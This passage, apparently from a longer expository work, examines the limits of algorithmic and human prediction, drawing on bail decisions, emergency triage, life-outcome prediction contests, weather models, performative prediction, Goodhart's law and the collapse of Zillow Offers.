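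Angelova and colleagues then compared the better judges with the rest. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used. Experience and a law degree made no detectable difference, although former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. The groups differed most clearly in how they used facts outside the tool. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

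The weaker judges acted on many false broken legs. They were more likely than the better judges to detain people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact was a good predictor of risk. They were also more likely to release people whom court staff had flagged as a threat or for similar reasons, even though these flags did predict trouble. After a hearing in which an unrelated defendant was accused of a serious violent crime committed while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges did not become stricter.

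These judges were not really the people on the spot that Hayek described, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The better judges' rate of missed hearings and new arrests was about 1.5 percentage points lower than the tool's, but it is unclear what information they used. When the researchers coded further facts from the report, such as homelessness, and used them to predict these judges' decisions, the predicted decisions showed almost none of that advantage. The judges may have noticed details that the researchers did not code. They also ordered drug treatment and supervision more often, so part of their success may have come from changing defendants' behaviour rather than predicting it.

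### A test for missing information

A person can be less accurate than an algorithm overall and still know something useful that it lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, devised a test for this. They group cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart, then check whether the person's judgement still predicts the outcome within a group. If it does, the person must be using information that the algorithm is not.

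Suppose 100 emergency patients all get the same risk score, and 40 of them turn out to need urgent treatment. The algorithm can only give each of them a 40% risk. A doctor admits 60 of the patients and sends 40 home. If the doctor were guessing, about 40% of each group would need treatment. But if 36 of the 60 admitted patients need it (60%) and only 4 of the 40 sent home do (10%), the doctor has separated patients who looked identical in the data.

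The test also leads to better predictions. Predicting a 40% risk for everyone in the group produces an average squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Predicting 60% for the admitted patients and 10% for the others reduces it to 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.18. Alur and colleagues prove that if the algorithm has no predictive power left within a group, the improvement there is at least four times the square of the covariance between the person's decisions and the outcomes, a measure of how far the two vary together. Here the covariance is 0.36 (the share of patients who were both admitted and in need) minus 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.12. The guaranteed improvement is therefore 4 × 0.12² = 0.0576, just under the actual 0.06.

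Forming the groups is the difficult step. Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine facts, including pulse and blood pressure. The strictest approach is to group only patients who match on all nine facts, so no algorithm using those facts could tell them apart. But this split the 2,893 patients in the main sample into 669 groups, most of them tiny. Grouping patients by their score gives larger groups, but a better algorithm might tell apart patients with the same score.

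As a compromise, they chose one family of algorithms, decision trees with at most three yes-or-no questions about a patient, and formed seven groups within which no such tree could predict the outcome much better than chance. In the 724 patients they had set aside for testing, the doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within groups, so the doctors were using something that no tree of this kind could extract from the data.

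Yet the doctors were not very accurate. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% turned out to need it. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 was right more often (60% of the time, against 55%) and missed only slightly more of the patients in need. Adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions cut the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The doctors' knowledge was most useful in one of the seven groups. If doctors had decided only for that group and a fixed rule had covered the other 86% of patients, 54% of the patients who did not need a bed would have been admitted, instead of 77%. Of those who did need one, 97.4% would have been admitted, below the 99% expected under medical guidelines.

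A more complex algorithm might find the doctors' information in the nine facts, so the result does not prove that it was absent from them. Admission itself may also have affected the outcome, because the study counted urgent treatment in hospital as one sign that a patient had needed a bed. The researchers reduced this problem by also counting patients who went home and had to return within 30 days. It was also reduced because the specialists who decided on treatment were usually not the doctors who had decided on admission.

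### Notes, messages and images

The nine facts leave out most of what is in a patient's file. Language models can read the rest, so a fact no longer has to fit into a column of numbers for a computer to use it. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, models in 2025 could already take in hundreds of pages at once, and some a couple of thousand. OpenAI's o1 was working from the written text when it outperformed physicians on emergency records.

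In the example of the 100 patients, suppose the doctor admitted those who looked grey. If a nurse wrote "pale and clammy" in the notes, a language model could separate the same patients, and the doctor's decision might add nothing. A model that can interpret images might do the same from a photograph. If nobody recorded how the patients looked, the model would have to give them all about the same risk. Repeating Alur and colleagues' test with a language model's estimate in place of the decision trees would measure how much of the doctors' advantage is left. Their experiment cannot show this, because the algorithms had only the score and the nine facts behind it.

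Tacit knowledge is a less clear case. A model can learn from thousands of examples of what experts did, even if no expert can state the rule, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite systems that learned workers' methods from transcripts. This works only if the recording includes whatever the expert reacted to. Recording more also adds misleading details, such as a defendant's grooming, which seems to sway judges when they see the defendant, along with useful ones.

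A system that can send messages could ask for facts that only someone on the spot knows, such as whether the defendant's sister will drive him to court. But the sister has a reason to say yes even if it isn't true, and a judge who asked her would have the same problem. Hayek thought that others could use local knowledge if its holder actively cooperated, but people may not cooperate with a system that could use their answers against them or their families.

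People also have to keep finding things out. Somebody who investigates a particular problem usually learns something general too, which adds to what everyone knows (Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge*, 2026). In the model in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back on learning in response, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the personal advice remains good. A related model, in Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues' *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), suggests that replacing several specialised local systems with one global system worsens learning about at least one aspect of the world.

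Both results are theoretical, and how readily people would stop learning is an empirical question. In a hospital, the first sign might be shorter notes. If doctors examined patients less carefully because a model had already estimated the risk, they would record less, and the model would have less information about the next patient.

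## Why more data stops improving predictions

Even a machine with a complete and accurate file on a defendant would make mistakes, because some of what decides the outcome has not happened yet. The defendant might lose his job a week after the bail hearing. More data can reduce some prediction errors, but not this kind. This limit applies even when nobody reacts to the prediction. Predictions that change people's behaviour create further problems.

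### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide prediction error into two parts. They start with a group of people whose recorded facts are all the same. A model has to make the same prediction for everyone in the group, and the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the group's true average outcome. *Irreducible error* is the spread of people's outcomes around that average. *Learning error* is the gap between the model's prediction and the average, which exists because the model has to estimate the average from past cases. When both are squared and averaged over everybody,

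expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Suppose two 15-year-olds have identical childhood records, but one has a grade average of 2.0 and the other 3.0. A model predicts 2.7 for both. Its squared errors are 0.49 and 0.09, which average 0.29. The best possible prediction, 2.5, would still be off by half a point for each of them, so 0.25 of the error is irreducible. The remaining 0.04 is learning error. Training on more cases could remove at most that 0.04, by moving the prediction from 2.7 to 2.5.

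Learning error combines the bias and noise that also affect human judges. For a trained model, noise means that its predictions would have been different if it had been trained on a different sample of past cases.

"More data" can mean more people or more facts about each person, and these have different effects.

| Change | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| More past cases | Stays the same | Falls |
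| More facts about each person | Falls if the facts are relevant | May rise |
| More computing or a better method | Stays the same | Can fall |

Extra facts can increase learning error because they leave fewer past cases for each combination of facts, as in the New York bail records. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a million ways, but a long-running survey usually covers a few thousand people at most.

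### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017, hundreds of researchers competed to predict what would happen to a group of American children and their families. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, which used a long-running study of children born in large cities around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families. At intervals from the children's birth to age nine, interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and the children, visited homes, and tested the children.

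The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers used the other half to test the predictions.

The score was R², the share of squared error that a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone. Of the 160 teams with valid entries, the best scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, which left about 80% of the error, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

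The organisers compared the entries with a simple formula that used four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The best entries were only slightly better than this formula, and many were worse.

The teams used a wide range of methods but tended to make large errors about the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. This suggests that a cleverer method would not have helped much. But a larger sample might have reduced some of the remaining error, because every team learned from the same small one.

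To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. Some causes of the prediction errors arose after the data ended at age nine. Charles (the names are pseudonyms) had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother made him work upstairs. Other causes already existed, but the survey had no questions about them. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school and her grandparents had helped her enrol in a better one. The survey also recorded some facts too crudely. Hennessey's mother sometimes threw her out of the house, but Hennessey could only describe their relationship as "not very close", the lowest option.

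Such explanations are easy to find afterwards. Plenty of children play video games in basements and still get good grades, so knowing about Charles's basement might not have improved the prediction much. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have made the models much more accurate. Different things affected different children, and a survey that covered them all would need far more families to show how much each one matters.

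To test whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The models did well mainly on outcomes that change slowly or follow a regular course, such as whether the child's parents were married (0.63) and the child's height (0.62).

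### Whether irreducible error is permanent

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) object that the word "irreducible" makes error sound permanent, when it depends on what researchers chose to measure. A question about helpful neighbours might have removed some of the error in Lola's case. They argue that nobody can know how close predictions are to their limit, because nobody knows what people will be able to measure in future. Better measurements may one day make life outcomes easy to predict.

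Lundberg and colleagues also define irreducible error relative to a given set of facts, so they disagree with Yan and Rahal mostly about whether predictions will improve. Lundberg and colleagues expect poor predictions to remain the norm with data from long-running surveys, while Yan and Rahal think it is too early to tell. Either way, a judge who has to decide today is limited by the facts available now.

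A Dutch contest shows how much larger and richer data can help. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams could train their models on government registers covering about four million people, with details of their work, income, homes and relatives from as early as 1995. Others used a survey that had known outcomes for only 987 people in the training data but included a question about whether they intended to have a child.

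The contest scored models by F1, which is high only if a model identifies most of the people who have a child and wrongly flags few others. The maximum is 1. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which made a high score easier to get, and adjusting for this cut the survey model's score to 0.63. The remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. But when the researchers tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had the lower squared error. A formula that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64 on the original survey test, better than most entries.

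Adding more people to the register model's training data made little difference beyond about 100,000. Different facts were more useful. The survey model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 when the researchers gave it the register model's predictions, partly because the registers contained facts that the survey lacked.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error came from chance. They simulated a population in which a model knew everything relevant except who would happen to conceive, miscarry or have a contraceptive fail. The model scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a population like the survey's, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. Chance in reproduction therefore explains only part of the real models' error. The highest possible score may be lower than the simulation suggests, because it left out chance events such as meeting a partner or losing a job.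 It could be higher if doctors learned to predict conception and miscarriage better.

Language models offer another way to reduce learning error. One team in the Dutch contest rewrote people's records as text and trained a large language model on them. It scored 0.57, slightly below the best register model, which used a more conventional method that combines many decision trees. The teams submitted their work in 2024, so this result is a poor guide to what current models can do. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach with a 24-billion-parameter model, so that general knowledge from its earlier training could make up for the small size of most long-running surveys.

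General knowledge may help a model estimate how children usually react to a parent's death, but it can't show which parents will die. Bella, another child in the American study, had a happy childhood but began to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly. He died after the period the data covered, so no model using those data could have accounted for his death.

### Hit songs, revolutions and romance

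Outcomes are also hard to predict when people copy each other, because a small early lead can grow. Salganik had studied this with Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts. Their *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), often called the Music Lab experiment, let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by little-known bands on a website and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The website assigned the others at random to one of eight groups, where they could also see how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song.

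Every group began with the same songs, no downloads and similar listeners. Different songs won in different groups, so quality alone did not decide success. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th among visitors who could not see other people's choices, but first in one of the eight groups and 40th in another. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. When the website listed songs in order of popularity, which made the leaders more prominent, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

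Before the experiment began, the groups did not differ in any way that a computer could have used to predict where "Lockdown" would win. The difference in outcome came from which listeners arrived first and what they happened to choose. More data about the songs or the listeners could not have removed this error, but data on the first few hundred downloads in each group probably would have reduced it.

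Sunstein has warned against asking AI to predict hits, revolutions or romance, and he uses the experiment as evidence about hits. In his essay *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), he explains that algorithms fail in such cases because they lack the necessary data. The outcome may depend on chance meetings, mood, timing or preferences that people hide.

An example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) illustrates the case of revolutions. There are 100 people in a square. One will riot whatever happens, one will join when one other person is rioting, one will join when two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter needed two instead, the first person would riot alone, even though an opinion poll would find hardly any difference between the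 two crowds.

A machine that knew everybody's threshold could predict both outcomes exactly, so this uncertainty comes from missing knowledge rather than chance. But people under a dictatorship have good reason to hide what they think, and may not know what they would do until the moment comes. More computing power would not reveal their thresholds. A machine might still tell that a revolution is much more likely in one country than in another, which would help an embassy decide where to prepare an evacuation. Forecasting tournaments test how accurate such probabilities are.

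The evidence on romance is weaker. Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, gave students questionnaires covering more than 100 traits and preferences before a speed-dating event. Machine learning could partly predict who would like most of their dates and who would be popular, but not which particular pairs would be especially attracted to each other. The study involved only a few hundred students, and the questionnaires may have missed whatever mattered, so it can't rule out that other information would predict this attraction.

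Whether a coin flip can be predicted depends on when the prediction is due. The law professor Rozenshtein, introducing a podcast interview with Sunstein, adds coin flips to the list of things that AI cannot predict, and before an ordinary toss nobody can do better than 50%. Once the coin is in the air, its speed and spin largely determine how it will land. The mathematician Persi Diaconis and colleagues built a machine that tosses a coin so consistently that it lands the same way every time.

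People can also profit from predictions that are often wrong. If a model raised each band's chance of a hit from 2% to 4%, a record company that signs fifty bands could expect two hits instead of one, even though the model would still be wrong about nearly every band it recommended.

### Chaos and the weather

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in nature and every force acting on it, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Knowing *almost* everything can be far less useful, because in a chaotic system tiny differences in the starting conditions grow into large ones, even if the system follows exact laws and involves no chance.

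Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every *T* days, and that the starting error is a fraction *e* of the largest possible error, at which point the forecast is useless. The forecast then lasts for

*t* = *T* × log₂(1 / *e*) days.

If errors double every two days and the starting error is 1% of the maximum, the forecast lasts 2 × log₂(100), or about 13 days. Measuring the weather ten times more accurately adds 2 × log₂(10), or just under 7 days. A 60-day forecast would need a starting error of about a billionth of the maximum. Real errors grow more slowly as they approach the maximum, so the formula is only a rough guide.

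It also sets no final limit, because each tenfold improvement adds the same number of days. A fixed limit exists only if small errors grow faster than large ones, which meteorologists call the "real" butterfly effect. If each tenfold improvement added half as many days as the one before (6.6, then 3.3, then 1.7), all future improvements together would add at most about 13 days.

Meteorologists have long put the limit of useful weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report based on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They took the recorded weather on a given day in 2020 as the starting conditions and repeatedly adjusted them until GraphCast's forecast matched what happened as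 closely as possible. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of cases, the forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They still think the results indicate that large weather patterns are predictable for more than two weeks, and that small errors may affect these patterns less than meteorologists had assumed.

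*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. AI weather models learn from records that leave out small, fast movements of the air, so they simulate a smoother atmosphere in which tiny errors grow too slowly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) found the same weakness in four more recent models. If the butterfly effect does limit real forecasts, a model without it is a poor way to measure that limit.

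Leaving out detail also seems to improve forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps reproduced the growth of small errors more realistically, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. This comparison is not conclusive, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error. The researchers therefore also trained models on a simplified mathematical system with slow, large-scale variables and fast, small-scale ones. With complete data on both, at the finest time step, the butterfly-like growth appeared and forecasts of the large-scale variables became about seven times worse than with only coarse data. A model trained only on the large scales can learn the average effect of the small ones without having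 to track their errors.

Even so, AI has overturned one supposed limit on weather forecasting. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, an earlier estimate held that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10^30 years of records. Current AI models use about 40 years and outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. The old estimate applied to a method that searches for a past day almost identical to today, whereas a neural network can learn from many partly similar days and places. It is still unknown whether the two-week limit is a property of the atmosphere, and Vonich and Hakim do not know whether anyone could find their improved starting conditions in time to use them.

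### Overfitting and simple rules

A model *overfits* when it learns chance patterns in past data that do not recur. Suppose a researcher has ten past cases, each with a yes-or-no outcome, and tests 1,000 yes-or-no facts unrelated to the outcome. If each fact is as random as a coin toss, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten outcomes. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 matches them all is about 62%. A rule based on that fact would be right in every past case but only half the time in new ones. More computing makes this problem worse if the researcher uses it to test more facts on the same ten cases.

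The usual protection is to test a model on cases it did not learn from. This is not enough if a researcher tries thousands of models and reports the best score, because that score will be partly due to luck. Cantrell and colleagues therefore chose each winning model using one set of families and measured its accuracy on another. They also compared it with a formula that used only one variable. The winning model's median advantage in R² was 0.01, and the one-variable formula did better for 31% of outcomes.

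The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can beat complex models when data are scarce or conditions change quickly. A rule with nothing to estimate from the data cannot overfit, the advantage Dawes's equal weights had in small samples.

His best-known example is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate how many American doctor visits were for flu-like illness. Official figures took a week or two to appear, and Google hoped searches would show the current level sooner. Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with past official figures and kept the 45 that worked best together. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, points out that the engineers had only 1,152 data points to match. They had to throw out terms about high-school basketball, which has nothing to do with flu but is also popular in winter.

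Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009. Google revised the system, but it then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022), Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and two colleagues compared its estimates with those of a rule that copied the latest official figure. Over about eight years, the rule's average error was roughly half that of Google's system.

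Copying the latest figure works because flu levels usually change little from one week to the next, but it is always late when an outbreak begins or ends, which is when a hospital most needs a warning. Part of Google's mistake was leaving out the latest official figure, the most useful number available. Searches did contain some useful information, since Lazer and colleagues found that combining them with the delayed official figures gave better estimates than either alone.

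Complex models have a clearer advantage when there are many cases and no single fact provides most of the predictive power. In the Dutch registers, a simple formula based on age, sex, education, partner and existing children scored 0.19, compared with 0.59 for the best complex model. The registers did not record who wanted a child, so the model had to combine many weaker predictors, and it had data on four million people to learn from.

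## How decisions and new ideas change the future being predicted

A forecast about people can change what they do. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic. A forecast that a disease will spread can lead to drastic public health measures, and if they work, fewer people fall ill and the forecast looks wrong. More data about the disease would not have prevented this error, because the forecast itself prompted those measures. People also invent things that no past record contains. Both forecasts and inventions can cause *distribution shift*, a change in the world that makes the cases a system meets differ from those it learned from.

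### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank estimates how likely loan applicants are to default and charges more interest to those it considers risky. The extra interest then makes them more likely to default.

The bank trains a model on past loans and uses it to set interest rates. Some borrowers cannot keep up with the higher payments, and others respond by changing whatever the model uses to assess them. Records of the new loans therefore differ from those the model was trained on, and its predictions get worse. The bank then retrains the model on the new records and sets new rates, and the cycle repeats.

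The simplest version needs only one number. Suppose that 10% of a group would default at the lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds *e* percentage points of real defaults. After each round, the bank uses the default rate it has just observed as its next prediction, so

next prediction = 10 + *e* × last prediction.

| Round | Prediction if *e* = 0.5 | Prediction if *e* = 1.2 |
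|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 22% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 53.7% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 74.4% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 99.3% |

When *e* is 0.5, the predictions settle at 20%, and their distance from 20% halves in every round. A prediction of 20% comes true, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining would change nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. When *e* is 1.2, each rise in the prediction causes an even larger rise in defaults. The seventh prediction would be 129%, which is impossible, so a real bank would have stopped lending to the group by then.

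Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes. The other two numbers describe the penalty for errors. γ is the slowest rate at which the penalty's slope changes as the model changes, and β is a ceiling on how fast that slope changes when either the model or the data change. If the bank scores itself by squared error, γ and β are both 2, and the condition is that *e* must be below 1. Retraining may never settle if the condition fails.

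Sometimes no stable prediction exists. Suppose every driver in a town follows an app that predicts which of two roads will be clear. The road it picks then fills up. If the app's makers retrain it each night on the day's traffic, it will switch roads every morning, and a faster computer would not help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions strongly affect outcomes, a single stable model may not exist, or may be extremely hard to compute. The app's makers could avoid the switching by sending half the drivers down each road, but then they would no longer be making one prediction for everybody.

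Economists studied forecasts that change their own outcomes long before machine learning. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to Oskar Morgenstern in 1928 and lists later work by Herbert Simon, among others. In a 1954 paper on election polls that sway voters, Simon showed that a pollster can publish a forecast that still comes true, provided that the voters' response changes smoothly with the published figure and the pollster knows what that response will be. The same applies to an epidemic forecast. If 30,000 people would fall ill without a forecast, and frightened people prevent one case for every two predicted, a forecast of 20,000 will be correct. The difficulty is finding out how people will react, since past data may come from a time when nobody was publishing forecasts.

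The loop also affects generative models, because some of the text and images they learn from came from earlier models. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, reports a proof that repeated retraining still stabilizes if the share of generated material is small enough.

### Why a stable prediction can be a bad one

The bank's stable prediction that 20% of the group will default is correct, but only 10% would have defaulted at the lowest interest rate. Half of the defaults therefore happen because the prediction leads the bank to charge a higher rate. Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal this, because the predictions match the outcomes. The bank would have to offer the lowest rate to some of the applicants it considers risky and compare their default rate with that of similar applicants charged more.

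Human decision-makers can also make their own predictions come true, but because they disagree with each other, researchers can compare what happens to similar people who were treated differently. This made it possible to study bail decisions in New York, where some judges were more lenient than others with similar defendants. If every bank used the same model, an applicant would get the same answer everywhere, and nobody could see what effect the model was having.

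A stable model may not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. In a simplified version, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the prediction is 50%, and every 10 points added to the prediction raise the chance of heads by 2 points. The stable prediction is 75%, because predicting 25 points above 50% raises the chance of heads by 5 points, from 70% to 75%. If the model predicts 83% instead, the chance of heads rises only to about 77%, so the prediction is too high. But the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

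In general, if the coin's probability of heads starts μ above one half and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect, the stable prediction is μ / (1 − ε) above one half and the most accurate prediction is μ / (1 − 2ε) above it. The two are close when ε is small. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) states more generally that the best achievable model is never less accurate than a stable one.

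This gives a company that cares only about accuracy a reason to prefer exaggerated predictions. Perdomo and colleagues mention that recommendations shape people's preferences. A video service could improve its predictions by learning more about its viewers' tastes, or by showing them so little variety that their tastes narrowed. Its accuracy score would not show which of these had happened.

### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

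The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern in past data may not survive a change of policy, because people adjust to the new policy. This argument is known as the *Lucas critique*. The legal scholar Fagan (2022), in *The Un-Modeled World*, gives the example of a dam that Wisconsin builds to protect 2,000 families from floods. Safer land attracts newcomers, so the dam may protect 2,200 families, while some original residents may leave because they find it ugly. Lucas was concerned with forecasts of the whole economy. Past figures might show low unemployment in years of high inflation, but if a government creates inflation to get people into work, workers will come to expect it and demand higher wages, and the pattern will no longer hold.

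*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a statistical pattern to break down once people use it to control behaviour. Suppose a bank finds that people with few open credit lines usually repay their loans. If it starts to favour them, applicants will close accounts before they apply. Their scores will improve, but they will be no more likely to repay. Perdomo and colleagues built a simulation like this from real credit data. They assumed that applicants would change features such as the number of open credit lines in proportion to the weight the bank gave each feature, and that these changes would not affect who defaulted. They kept age fixed because applicants cannot change it.

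Economists try to answer Lucas's objection with *structural models*, which represent what people want and use this to predict how they would respond to an untried policy. Fagan accepts that machine learning has improved these models, but argues that they still fail when something nobody imagined changes what people want or do. A model might predict that larger prison yards reduce violence. If a pandemic then leads prisoners to keep their distance anyway, larger yards may reduce violence much less.

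Both problems affect people as well as machines. An official who promotes police officers for making many arrests will get more arrests. Understanding why people behave as they do protects a decider against both problems. A loan officer has some of this understanding from ordinary life, while a model trained only on repayment records has none. A language model has at least been trained on a great deal of text about how people get round rules, so the difference between people and machines depends on the kind of machine.

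### Popper, Knight and Rescher

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on future discoveries. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover, because anyone who could state the discovery today would already have made it. A forecaster in 1900, for example, could not have described what antibiotics would do for surgery without knowing that antibiotics were possible.

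The argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but it allows vaguer predictions. An engineer can expect batteries to become cheaper without knowing which new material will make them so. One party can also predict another's discoveries, as a teacher does when a pupil is about to find a proof the teacher already knows. Popper applied his argument to calculating machines as well as scientists, and held that neither could predict its own future results. A machine that knew more than people might therefore foresee some of their discoveries, but it couldn't foresee its own. The argument gives people no advantage, and they would be worse placed than the machine if it made most of the discoveries.

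In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for calculable chances, such as a casino's odds, and "uncertainty" for chances that nobody can measure. An insurer can combine thousands of possible house fires into a fairly steady annual cost, but it cannot do this for an event with no precedent. Knight regarded profit as the reward for taking responsibility for decisions under this kind of uncertainty. His distinction identifies a limit of calculation, but it doesn't show that human judgement is reliable beyond that limit. The success of some entrepreneurs makes it look reliable, partly because few people study those who went bankrupt.

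The philosopher Nicholas Rescher pointed out a narrower limit, that a computer can never perfectly predict its own predictive performance. If a program could predict exactly how far each of its forecasts would miss, it could correct them all, and none would miss. It can estimate its average error from past cases, but the estimate is less reliable the less future cases resemble past ones. The same is true of a judge. This is a reason to have another person or program check a forecaster's confidence.

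### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, learned in 2021 how unreliable forecasts of home prices can be. Since 2018, its Zillow Offers business had been buying, renovating and reselling homes. To set its offers, it had to forecast what a home would sell for three to six months later. Zillow told investors that, after testing the idea on historical data and in simulations, it had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even.

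Much of what outsiders know about how Zillow priced homes comes from a shareholder lawsuit, *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022). According to the shareholders' allegations, which are not findings of fact, an algorithm estimated a home's current value and a human pricing expert adjusted the figure. Other models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021, Zillow allegedly began using the algorithm's estimate as its initial offer in some places, without the expert's adjustment.

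The pandemic froze the housing market and then drove prices up faster than ever before. In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made almost 6% per home, about three times the upper limit of its target, and a senior executive attributed much of this to rising prices. Zillow's forecasts were therefore already badly wrong, although the errors had so far worked in its favour.

According to the shareholders, Zillow was also buying fewer homes than it wanted and had concluded that its models underestimated price growth. In June it changed the algorithm to respond faster to current trends. In a programme called Project Ketchup, it also raised its offers an average of 4% to 8% above the prices the algorithm and analysts had suggested. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) puts these increases at up to 7%.

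Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, more than twice as many as in the second, but sold only 3,032, the technology news site GeekWire reported. Then the market cooled. An analyst firm looked at 650 of Zillow's homes and found 66% listed for less than Zillow had paid, at an average discount of 4.5%.

On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". The part of the company that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax that year, according to Zillow (2022). When it announced the closure, Zillow also overestimated its further losses on homes. It expected to write off another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, but homes sold for more than it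 had predicted and the figure was $93 million.

The lawsuit lasted for years. In October 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's appeal. *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026) reported that the company had agreed to pay without admitting wrongdoing. A judge still has to approve the settlement. The case was about whether executives misled investors, so it doesn't show how good the model was.

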